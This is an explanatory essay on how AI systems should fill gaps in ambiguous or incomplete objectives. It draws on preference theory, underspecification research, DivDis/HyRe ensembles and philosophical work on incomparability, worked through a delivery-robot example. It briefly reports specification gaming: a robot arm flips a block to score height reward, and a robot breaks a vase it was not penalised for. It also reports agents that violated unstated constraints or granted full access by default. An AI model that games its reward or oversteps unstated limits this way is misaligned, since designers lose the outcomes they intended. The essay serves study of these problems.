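# Completing an ambiguous AI objective without treating different values as equal

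## What it means for an objective to be ambiguous or incomplete

An AI system's specification is whatever its designer gives it to indicate what it should pursue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could cause catastrophes, lists the usual forms as instructions, reward functions, examples, constraints and performance measures. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses the word more broadly, to include the training environment and the learning algorithm. Specifications are finite, and designers leave gaps in them for the same reason that the parties to a contract do, because they cannot foresee every situation. The system still has to do something in the situations they missed. Counting two options as equal whenever nobody has said which is better is convenient, but it can erase a difference that matters to a designer who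 never ranked them.

### Several readings, silence and error

A specification is ambiguous on a point when its words or data have more than one reasonable reading, and incomplete when nothing in it bears on the point. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test of AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) built around this distinction. It has 48 computer tasks, each with a full version and variants in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In the full version of one file-counting task, the agent must produce a line count. In the ambiguous variant, it must produce a suitable summary of the file, which might or might not be a line count. In the missing variant, it learns which file to use but not what to produce.

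Ordinary requests can be ambiguous or incomplete. "Finalize" can mean save or send, and *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when to hold back, includes five cases built on verbs like this. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. When a model happened to choose the less risky reading, the paper calls the outcome "safety-by-luck". *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports a case in which a user asked an agent to share some notes with a person the user knew only slightly. The agent, running on the older model GPT-4.1, left the access level at its default, "Full Access". The paper classifies this request as ambiguous, but it seems more accurate to call it incomplete, since no reading of "share" specifies an access level.

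Training data can be ambiguous too. Kenton and colleagues point to cases where many models fit the training examples equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The examples are then compatible with several objectives, just as "finalize" is compatible with two actions.

The distinction matters because closer reading can resolve an ambiguity but can't supply a missing preference, which has to come from outside the text. Huang and colleagues found that agents respected the intended constraints in 98.7% of runs when the task stated them, in 46.6% when the wording was ambiguous and in 4.7% when the constraints were missing. The agents finished the task about equally often in all three conditions (77.0%, 72.3% and 77.5%). The 4.7% reflects how seldom their default behaviour matched the unstated wish, in tasks where the researchers had deliberately provided tools for violating it.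 It does not measure disobedience, since the agents could not read a restriction that nobody had written down.

An objective can also be simply wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. The reward gave a definite number for every position of the block, so it was neither ambiguous nor incomplete, but the number was wrong. Kenton and colleagues call this misspecification, a gap between what the designer intended and implemented.

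In practice, omissions and mistakes are hard to separate, because a formula that returns a number for every outcome implicitly values even the things its designer had no view about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Its designer never decided that vases are worthless, but the formula wrongly treats them that way by giving the same total whether or not the vase breaks. The objective, in the paper's words, "may implicitly express indifference" to the vase, so the robot will break it for even a tiny advantage.

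*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an incomplete specification is not unsafe in itself, since the danger depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions open to the system. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat a written description of a research method as not ready if two competent people could implement it in materially different ways and there is no evidence of which way its author intended. Details such as random seeds and file paths may stay open. They count inconsistency as a separate defect. For example, a designer who says both that route one is better than route two and that route two is better than route one has left no gap, but no ranking can satisfy both statements.

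### Better, equal and unranked

The vocabulary for all this comes from the theory of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds it from a single relation, "at least as good as". For two alternatives x and y, that is, two outcomes or courses of action between which someone must choose:

- x is better than y (strict preference) if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x;
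- x and y are equal (economists say "indifferent") if each is at least as good as the other.

Two options are unranked if nobody has said, and nobody can infer, that either is at least as good as the other. Equal options differ because each is judged at least as good as the other. Someone who would rather have soup than salad has a strict preference. Two ten-euro notes are equal for nearly everyone, and adding a coin to either makes it the better option. Two dishes that a diner has never tasted or thought about are unranked.

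A pair of outcomes can be unranked because nobody has compared them, or because somebody has compared them and found no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If that person has thought it through and finds that neither outcome is better and that they are not equal, the two are incomparable. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) ask whether incompleteness reflects "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence". They think both occur, and that the difference matters in practice because it affects what information is worth collecting.

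A partial ranking is a consistent ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. (Mathematically, it is an incomplete preorder: everything is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.) A knockout tournament produces one, if beating someone counts as being better. Suppose Ann beats Bea, Cleo beats Dot, and Ann beats Cleo in the final. Ann ranks above everyone and Cleo above Dot, but the results don't rank Bea against Cleo or Dot. A completion ranks every pair and keeps all the judgements already made. One completion puts Ann first, Cleo second, and Bea and Dot joint third. Another puts Ann first, Bea second, Cleo third and Dot fourth. The "joint third" in the first is only a convention for printing results, not a finding that Bea and Dot are equally good.

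An equivalence rule defines when two things may count as the same. For example, a library may treat any copy of a novel as the one a reader asked for. This rule fails when a reader wants the copy with her grandfather's notes in the margin. Such a failure is called a value collapse, in which a rule treats things as equal even though they differ in a way someone cares about. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper about programming in ordinary language, describes every task as defining a class of acceptable outputs, any of which will do, and notes that some of the requirements for belonging to that class are implicit. A rule that defines the class using only the explicit words will accept outputs that the person who set the task would reject.

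### A robot with four routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a house by four routes. Its designer has told it that the faster route is better when plant damage is equal, and that the less damaging route is better when time is equal. The designer did not say how many minutes a plant is worth, and did not mention noise.

| Route | Minutes | Plants crushed | Wakes the household | Utility | With w = 1 | With w = 2 |
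|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | no | −(10 + 4w) | −14 | −18 |
| A+ | 9 | 4 | no | −(9 + 4w) | −13 | −17 |
| B | 16 | 0 | no | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| C | 16 | 0 | yes | −16 | −16 | −16 |

The designer's statements rank only one of the six pairs among these four routes. A+ is better than A because it does the same damage in less time. A and A+ are both faster than B and C but do more damage, so neither statement applies to those pairs. B and C take the same time and do the same damage, and neither statement applies to them either.

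The designer's words could also have been ambiguous. If it were unclear whether "plants" includes the weeds in the lawn, the number of plants crushed on route A would depend on the reading. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone agrees on the counts, so its only gaps are things the designer didn't address.

The last three columns need some explanation. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the system is built or trained to make the total large. The robot might lose one point for every minute on the road and w points for every plant it crushes. A utility function assigns one number to each whole alternative, with larger numbers for better ones. For the robot the two amount to the same thing, since the total reward collected along a route is the utility of that route:

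utility = −(minutes + w × plants crushed)

Here w is the number of minutes that one plant is worth. It is greater than zero, because the designer said that less damage is better when time is equal, but its exact value is unknown. An admissible objective is a fully specified objective that agrees with everything the designer has said, and every positive w gives one. A programmer could set w to 1, which sends the robot along A+, or to 2, which sends it along B or C, without contradicting the designer. Setting w to 0 would be a mistake, because the robot would then rate a slow route that flattens the garden the same as an equally slow route that spares it.

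A single utility function always ranks every pair. The Stanford entry notes that a function can match a ranking exactly, giving one alternative a larger number than another if and only if it is better, only when the ranking is complete. For a partial ranking, one can find functions that respect every judgement made, but each will also order pairs that nobody judged. The remedy is to keep all such functions and accept only the comparisons on which they agree. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods of this kind. In one of their examples, we know only that a person prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one scoring (0, 4, 0). If a score that two options share doesn't affect how they compare, she also prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). We still don't know whether she prefers (1, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2).

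Applied to the robot, the method gives A+ a one-minute lead over A whatever w is. A is better than B when w is below 1.5, and B is better when w is above it. For A+ and B, the crossing point is 1.75. Calling A and B equal, rather than unranked, would be a strong claim, because they are equal only if a plant is worth exactly ninety seconds, and nothing the designer said points to that value. The Stanford entry nonetheless suggests, in a parenthesis about combining several preferences, that "we can treat incompleteness as indifference". Doing so for every unranked pair would make A equal to B and B equal to A+ while A+ is better than A, which no utility function can represent.

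B and C raise a different problem. They each score −16 whatever w is, so every utility in the family rates them equally. But they tie because the formula has no term for noise, and the designer never said that noise doesn't matter. A formula that subtracts three minutes for waking the household is just as admissible, and strictly speaking, one that adds three minutes is too.

Counting the possible rankings shows how much the formula rules out. If ties are allowed, four routes have 75 complete rankings, and the 31 that put A+ above A are the completions of the designer's partial ranking. Varying w yields only five of these, exactly the five in which B and C tie. So among these four routes, the unknown w leaves the trade-off between time and plants fully open, but the formula ignores noise, though nobody decided that it should. If the designer does care about sleep, this is a value collapse.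 A small change to the numbers would make it worse. If C were one second faster than B, it would rank above B for every w. It would also rank above B if the robot took literally the designer's own statement that faster is better at equal plant damage.

### Ways to fill the gap

The designer, a programmer, or, when the delivery is due, the robot's own software has to decide what the robot does. Huang and colleagues say that an agent facing an unclear task can look for more information, ask the user, or go ahead on some interpretation. For completing an objective, it helps to divide these options slightly differently.

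One can interpret the objective by treating the designer's words and surroundings as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer who fenced off the flower beds probably wants w to be well above 1.75.

Asking one question, whether A+ or B is better, settles the trade-off for this delivery, since A is already ruled out. The question does not cover C, and someone who considers only minutes and plants will not think to ask about noise.

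A designer can complete the ranking with a rule, such as fixing w at 1 or treating alternatives as equal when they match on everything the objective mentions. A rule settles every case in advance and takes none of the designer's time, but different rules lead the robot to take different routes, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

The robot can also choose a route without completing the objective. It can discard A, because A+ is better under every w, and then pick among the remaining routes on other grounds, such as avoiding irreversible damage. If it takes B for that reason, nobody has to decide what a plant is worth before the delivery, and the designer can still do so later.

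## Finding the choices that a specification leaves open

With four routes and two stated preferences, a person can list by hand the pairs that the designer left open. A specification made of thousands of labelled examples is too large for that, so researchers train several models on the same data and look for inputs on which the models give different answers. The right way to treat each gap then depends on why the designer left it.

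### Reasons for silence

Wagner and colleagues place utterances on a "ladder of specification", according to how much of the speaker's meaning the words spell out. At the explicit end are redundant statements ("a cat, not a dog") and complete ones such as program code. Towards the other end, speakers leave things out, for one of four reasons:

- They have a clear intention and expect context to convey it. Someone who asks for "professional styling" assumes the usual design conventions.
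- They have a preference that they don't know about yet, and discover it when they see a result they dislike.
- They delegate the detail to someone whose judgement they trust, like a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment".
- They are truly indifferent, and any result will do.

The robot designer may have said nothing about noise for any of these reasons. The designer may have thought it obvious that a night delivery should be quiet, or may not think of noise until the household complains. The designer may also have left the matter to the programmer, or may know that the house is empty.

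Wagner and colleagues give the class of outputs that a task accepts an exact form. M is the set of possible outputs, and each constraint c, explicit or implicit, is a yes-or-no test, with c(y) = 1 when output y passes:

acceptable outputs = {y in M : c(y) = 1 for every explicit and every implicit constraint c}

Suppose the only explicit constraint is that the parcel reaches the house, which all four routes satisfy. If the designer also expects quiet, only A, A+ and B are acceptable, and a program that picks at random fails one time in four. A random pick is guaranteed to be acceptable only if the designer is truly indifferent among the four routes. Wagner and colleagues note that under delegation, "not all choices are acceptable". The engineer may choose the tools, but presumably not ones that take the website offline. The same instruction can express either indifference or delegation, so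 its wording alone doesn't show how much freedom the speaker has granted.

Yes-or-no tests are too coarse to show that route A+ is better than route A, because both pass. A designer who would accept either route may still prefer one, so two acceptable routes aren't necessarily equal.

Undiscovered preferences are also difficult because asking about them in advance gets no useful answer. Wagner and colleagues point to records of people using the image generator Midjourney, whose prompts grew longer and more complex as a session went on. Some of those users were probably finding out what they wanted, but others may have known all along and been clarifying their prompts after the program produced the wrong images. We would expect longer prompts in either case.

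The list omits the designer whose own values conflict. If she insists on both delivery within ten minutes and an undamaged garden, the set of acceptable routes is empty. Wagner and colleagues exclude such self-contradictory intentions from their framework. But her values can also conflict without contradiction, because she may care about both speed and plants without having decided how much each counts. Her silence about A+ and B then has none of the four causes. Context doesn't contain the answer, and seeing the routes may not produce one. She hasn't handed the decision to anyone, and she isn't indifferent.

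Conflicts of this kind are common in work on language models. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. They found 75 that treat the task as optimising for objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that are often multiple and conflicting. When annotators labelled each paper's goal, they chose "underspecified" most often. The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may state a goal in the full text.

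### Training the same model many times

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

Their simplest case is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they remain infectious. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but about 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with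 less than 5% in the second. The forecast depends on the value from which the fitting program happens to start.

Nobody can list the equally good solutions of a large neural network in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They retrained a network many times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which determines the random parts of training. After checking that the copies scored similarly on the ordinary test, they compared them on "stress tests", sets of inputs that differ from the training data in ways that matter in practice. They looked for large variation that the ordinary scores did not predict and that was too systematic to be chance.

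Fifty copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Two copies typically gave different labels to 16% of those images. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they differed on 51%. That figure needs some discounting because the copies already differed on about 25% of ImageNet images from the classes that the two datasets share. They were also right on only 26% of ObjectNet images, so many of the disagreements were between two wrong answers. Heavily pixelated images give clearer evidence that the copies differ, because the standard deviation of their accuracy rose to 2.4 points there, more than twenty times its value on clean images.

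In another experiment, 1,000 predictors of eye pressure used different members of clusters of closely correlated genetic variants. All performed similarly on British test data, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order). The language experiment comes closest to an unstated value. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' scores and human judgements ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for various professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A designer who cared about stereotyping but had only the ordinary test to go by would have left the degree of stereotyping to the random seed.

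The percentages are for networks from 2020. A larger image model in the same study had fewer disagreements, 6% on ImageNet and 25% on ObjectNet, so scale reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The method can also miss gaps in the specification, which D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a conservative indicator. Copies that differ only in their seed tend to share a bias toward simple rules. If they all learn the same shortcut, their outputs agree and the method doesn't detect the gap.

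### Making the models disagree on purpose

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a remedy known as DivDis, which trains models to disagree wherever the labelled data allow it. Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both get every picture right, and a cow in the desert would separate them. The procedure has five steps:

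1. Collect labelled examples and a second, unlabelled set from the setting where the model will work. The unlabelled set should contain combinations that the labelled one lacks.
2. Train a single network with several output layers, or "heads", and penalise every head for its errors on the labelled examples.
3. During the same training, penalise each pair of heads for the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled examples. Mutual information is zero when one head's answers carry no information about the other's.
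4. Rank the unlabelled examples by how far apart the heads' predictions are, and have a person label the few at the top.
5. Keep the head that gets most of those right.

The training therefore minimises a sum of three terms:

errors on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × deviation from expected label shares

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms. The third term stops a head from satisfying the second by giving every unlabelled picture the same label. Lee and colleagues used mutual information to push the heads towards statistical independence, rather than rewarding them for giving opposite answers, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to the background classifier still depends on the background.

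The researchers tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every waterbird in the labelled set appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from forcing the heads to disagree. With four extra labels, DivDis did better than two other methods that had 128. On a set of celebrity portraits, however, DivDis scored 55.0%, while the best rival scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with labels for the misleading attribute and 40.6% when they did not.

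A person can also choose between heads without labelling anything new, by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on. This may be more useful than labelling for finding gaps in the specification, because the maps would show a designer who had never thought about backgrounds that one of the heads relies on them.

### How the method has held up

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, under less favourable conditions. They varied the share of unlabelled images on which the misleading cue gives the right answer. DivDis worked best when that share was one half. D-BAT, which unlike DivDis pushes its models towards opposite answers, worked best when it was zero. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and using the second-best pretrained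 network instead of the best lowered it by up to 20. Adding heads did not help. With a second-best network on the bird photographs, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues assumed that the final step always picks the best head available, which favours the method in these figures.

They also proved that disagreement by itself guarantees very little. For a two-class problem with n test inputs, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data, any two of which agree on at most half of the test inputs, and none of which does better than chance on those inputs. The method can still work in practice because networks tend to learn some rules and not others, but whether those include the designer's rule depends on the network and the data.

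The later method in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need the separate unlabelled set. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses disagreement between heads to flag inputs that belong to none of the known classes, which is a different kind of gap because the designer's list of classes is incomplete. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines several related methods that search for the greatest possible disagreement, and finds that their training losses are not Bayes consistent. Minimizing these losses need not produce the greatest disagreement, even with unlimited data. If one of these methods finds no disagreement, that is therefore weak evidence that the data leave no choices open. The result does not apply to the loss in DivDis.

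Lee and Finn later turned to human preferences in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024), which attached 100 heads to a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human raters. The method, HyRe, relies on random differences built into the heads, with no explicit penalty for agreement. It then uses a few labelled comparisons from the intended user or task to weight each head in proportion to e^(−errors), so each additional mistake cuts a head's weight by a factor of about 2.7.

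On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original small model scored 88.4%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one labelled comparison per task, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights, computed from the test answers, would have scored 93.1%, so the heads contained useful interpretations of the data that ten labels were too few to identify. On four other datasets, where the inputs changed more than people's preferences did, reweighting did not improve the score.

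Lee and colleagues also tested HyRe on a gap that comes from conflicting values. They retrained one reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and another on judgements of which is more harmless. The first predicted 73.0% of the helpfulness judgements but only 32.6% of the harmlessness ones, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The second predicted 32.1% of the helpfulness judgements and 73.3% of the harmlessness ones. The trade-off was smaller with HyRe, where harmlessness labels raised the harmlessness score from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered the helpfulness score from 66.3% to 64.2%. But collecting more labels of either sort doesn't determine which value should prevail when the two conflict, so somebody has to choose which labels to collect, or whose.

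### Gaps that disagreement cannot show

DivDis formally treats two models as equivalent if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example. This rule can cause a value collapse when the unlabelled examples don't vary in something the designer cares about.

A concept from active learning, the study of programs that choose which examples to have labelled, illustrates the limit. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines the disagreement region of a set of hypotheses as the points on which at least two of them differ. Some learners request labels only inside this region. For the robot, the hypotheses are the admissible formulas and the points are pairs of routes. The table adds a noise term to the formula that subtracts n minutes' worth of utility for waking the household, where n may be any number.

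| Formula includes | Routes in the data | Pairs on which admissible formulas disagree |
|---|---|---|
| time, plants | A, A+, B, C | A–B, A–C, A+–B, A+–C |
| time, plants, noise | A, A+, B | A–B, A+–B |
| time, plants, noise | A, A+, B, C | A–B, A–C, A+–B, A+–C, B–C |

If the formula has no noise term, B and C still tie, and nothing marks the pair as open. If it has a noise term but the data contain no noisy route, n never affects a comparison, so formulas with very different values of n look identical. The disagreement region matches the five pairs that the designer left unranked only when the formula can express noise and the data contain some.

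Having noisy routes in the data is still not enough if noise always comes with something else. Suppose that A and A+ were noisy too, that B was quiet, and that the data contained no other routes. If the designer then chose B over A+, we could infer that 4w + n is greater than 7, but this could be because she values plants highly or because she values sleep. Similarly, the early case counts determined β − 1/D but not β or D separately. Benoit and colleagues describe the same limit for images, where accuracy falls to chance as the right cue and the misleading cue come to coincide throughout the unlabelled set. Adding a route like C, which is noisy and spares the plants, separates the two explanations, but someone must first suspect that noise matters and record it.

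Flagging a pair also doesn't show why the specification leaves that choice open. The formulas differ on B and C in the same way whether the designer considers the two routes equal or has never compared them.

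## Telling equal options from unranked ones

A designer who expresses no preference between two routes may regard them as equal or have no settled view of how they compare. A further question, which philosophers call the small-improvement test, often separates the two cases. Joseph Raz made it well known in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), although Ronald de Sousa had described a similar case in 1974.

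### The small-improvement test

For the delivery robot, the test has three steps:

1. Ask the designer whether route A (10 minutes, four crushed plants) or route B (16 minutes, none) is better. Suppose she prefers neither.
2. Improve one of the routes slightly, in a way that she has already said is better. Route A+ is route A with a minute saved.
3. Ask her whether A+ or B is better.

If she regards A and B as equal, she has to prefer A+ to B. A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. B can't also be at least as good as A+, because then A would be at least as good as A+ too, and she has said that A+ is better than A. So if she still prefers neither route in step 3, she doesn't regard A and B as equal.

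Recording both of the designer's answers as ties would make A and A+ equal, since each would equal B, and this contradicts her stated preference between them. The two ties also require different values for a plant, 1.5 and 1.75 minutes. A program that must fit one value to both, and penalises errors on each equally, will choose the midpoint, 1.625. It will then rank A+ above B and B above A, by half a minute each, although the designer declined to rank either pair.

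The test can miss a gap if the improvement is too large. Suppose the designer is sure only that a plant is worth between 1 and 1.7 minutes. She can't rank A and B, because the crossing point of 1.5 lies inside her range. But she prefers A+ to B, because A+ is better at every value below 1.75. An improvement of ten seconds instead of a minute would have revealed the gap.

False alarms are possible too, when someone has an exact value but can't perceive small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model such a person as able to choose only when the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. Suppose the designer values a plant at exactly 1.625 minutes and her threshold is 0.6 of a minute. She notices that A+ is a minute better than A, but each is only half a minute away from B, so she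 can't rank either against B, and her answers match those of a designer who has no exact value.

A second improvement distinguishes these two designers. A route that takes 8 minutes and crushes four plants would beat B by a minute and a half, which the designer with the threshold would notice. If the threshold is the same for every pair, two noticeable improvements to A always make the new route noticeably better than B, because A trails B by at most one threshold and the improvements add more than two. A fixed threshold therefore can't explain why a designer still can't choose after two such improvements.

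### What makes a choice hard

The simplest explanation is that one route is better but the designer doesn't know which, in which case she should look for more information, such as what the plants cost to replace. Epistemicism is the view that all hard choices are like this. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, rejects it, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Wang argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. He reports that most philosophers in the field agree. But an epistemicist can reply that the student still doesn't know how much each outcome matters, so the example isn't decisive.

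According to Raz's explanation, neither option is better and the two are not equal, so they are incomparable in the sense used here. If he is right about the routes, a plant has no true value in minutes for the designer to discover. She can let the robot take any route that isn't clearly worse than another. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine for small matters, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but inappropriate for the choice facing Sartre's student.

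Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that such options are comparable. Her example is about artists, but the argument also applies to the robot. Route B is clearly better than a ten-minute route that crushes four hundred plants. If that route is changed to spare one plant at a time until it crushes only four, it becomes route A. It seems implausible that a single plant could make two comparable routes incomparable, so A and B must be comparable. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, Chang concludes that options like these stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. In her later work, a person who faces options on a par can choose by committing to one of them. That is a reason for the robot to leave the decision to its designer, and Wang notes that Chang favours keeping a human in the loop.

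John Broome argues in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1998) that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. The plant-by-plant argument then looks suspect, because it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap. If Broome is right, the designer may draw a line anywhere in the borderline region, much as a legislature picks an age of adulthood, and should record that she stipulated it. Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by decree and lose nothing, but a decree in a case like the student's seems to leave a real question unanswered.

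The small-improvement test can't distinguish between these explanations, since under all of them, in both comparisons, the designer would prefer neither route. But her answers don't justify recording A and B as equal under any of these explanations. It makes sense to look for more information first, because this often takes little effort and, if it produces a preference, the problem was at least partly ignorance.

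### Reading indecision from choices

Sometimes the designer isn't available for questions but has left a record of choices. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?*, showed how such a record can separate indifference from indecision. They assume that an observer sees every option a person would be willing to choose from a set, and not just the one she takes. Suppose the robot's designer left this record:

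| Routes on offer | Routes she is willing to choose |
|---|---|
| A, B | A, B |
| A, A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+, B |
| A, A+, B | A+, B |

If A and B were equal, she would treat them alike in every set, but when A+ is added, she rejects A and still accepts B. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the standard test of consistency in economics. She was willing to choose A when B was available, so under the axiom, if she accepts B from the set of three, she should accept A as well. Eliaz and Ok's weaker version requires her to accept A from a set only if, for each option she does accept there, she has at some point accepted A while that option was available. She never accepts A when A+ is available, so her choices are consistent under this version and reveal incomplete preferences instead of a mistake.

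Their method treats two options as equal if the designer accepts both and no third option separates them. With only the four original routes, it could class B and C as equal, because A and A+ may compare with B exactly as they do with C. This could be another value collapse, since only C wakes the household. To find out, an observer would need a record that includes a slightly faster version of B. If the designer accepts both that version and C, she was not treating B and C as equal.

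### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

A robot can report that a choice is hard only if its software can distinguish equal routes from incomparable ones. Wang argues that the two standard ways of pursuing several objectives at once can't make this distinction, and he calls this the Identification Problem. The problem would arise even if every expert agreed, with certainty, that no exact exchange rate between efficiency and fairness is correct, because a system with one exact rate would still misrepresent their view.

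One standard method is a weighted sum of the objectives, such as the robot's formula. The other computes a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Judged on time and plants, A+, B and C are on the front, and A is not, because A+ dominates it.

Wang points out that being on the front doesn't show how the options compare. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on a front, though the choice between them is easy. A bundle of three apples and four oranges can be on a front with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper finds the two equal or incomparable.

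He is right about both methods, but they fail in opposite ways. A single weighted sum never leaves a pair unranked, while dominance leaves every trade-off unranked, even one second saved against a hundred crushed plants. Dominance produces the pattern used in the small-improvement test, in which A+ beats A and neither of them beats B or loses to it. But it would produce that pattern for any trade-off, including those the designer has already settled, and it can never rank two different trade-offs as equally good.

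A system's hesitation doesn't show that a choice is hard, either. A learned policy that gives two routes a 50% chance each may do so because they are equal, because it lacks data, or because the choice is hard. Wang thinks language models play the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and don't weigh options of their own. This is harder to accept for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, since the consequences are real however the agent arrives at its output. He is more persuasive when he points out that the experiments he reviews on the economic rationality of language models all assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they could not have detected incomparability.

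As a remedy, he proposes an ensemble of weighted-sum reward models with slightly different weights. As in the methods that Cailloux and Destercke describe, the agent prefers an option only if all the models do. If they all output a tie, the agent is indifferent, and if they conflict, the choice is hard. Wang takes the underlying idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible ways of ranking options to the members of a jury. With three values for the worth of a plant in minutes, the robot's ensemble would give these results:

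| Pair | w = 1 | w = 1.6 | w = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ is better |
| A, B | A | B | B | hard choice |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ | B | hard choice |
| B, C | tie | tie | tie | equal |

The ensemble passes the small-improvement test because the models still give conflicting rankings of A+ and B despite the saved minute. But it still treats B and C as equal, since all three formulas omit noise. The results also depend on the choice of weights. With 1.6 and 1.7, the models would all rank A+ above B and B above A, and no hard choice would remain. Wang says the weights should reflect the range of permissible trade-offs, but he gives no procedure for finding that range, and he presents the proposal as a concept he has not built.

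Wang also distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, an engineering method that guards against uncertainty about the weights. Robust optimisation assumes one correct set of weights, whereas the ensemble assumes no single correct set. But the same formulas would conflict over the same pairs under either assumption, so a conflict doesn't show whether asking the designer more questions would resolve it.

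### Forced choices and the option to decline

Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices. In the usual procedure for language models, a person sees two answers and has to pick one. A single pick doesn't show why the person made it. In Wang's holiday example, someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may already have preferred it, may have picked at random between incomparable cities, or may have formed the preference while deliberating.

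Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system that learns from her. She has no preference to guide her, so she may pick A+ on Monday and B on Tuesday. A learner that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error. A standard model of such errors is

chance of choosing A+ over B = Φ((u(A+) − u(B)) / (√2 × σ))

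where u is utility, σ is the typical size of the errors, and Φ converts a number into the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Φ of zero is one half. If the designer picks each route half the time, the learner will conclude that A+ and B have the same utility, so forcing her to choose has turned an unranked pair into an equal one.

Comparing her choices across several pairs can reveal the mistake. Suppose she also picks A+ over A 99% of the time. If B has the same utility as A+, the formula predicts that she will pick A over B only 1% of the time. If she picks A about half the time, no single utility function with one level of error fits her choices. This statistical version of the small-improvement test is not conclusive, because a single utility function could still fit if she makes much larger errors when trading time against plants than when comparing times alone.

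Wang claims that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This seems too strong for equality, given Eliaz and Ok's method. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2022 result by Ok and Tserenjigmid that separates indifference from indecision in randomly varying choices. Wang's claim holds up better for uncertainty, because a designer who is unsure which route is better could make the same choices as one who finds the routes incomparable.

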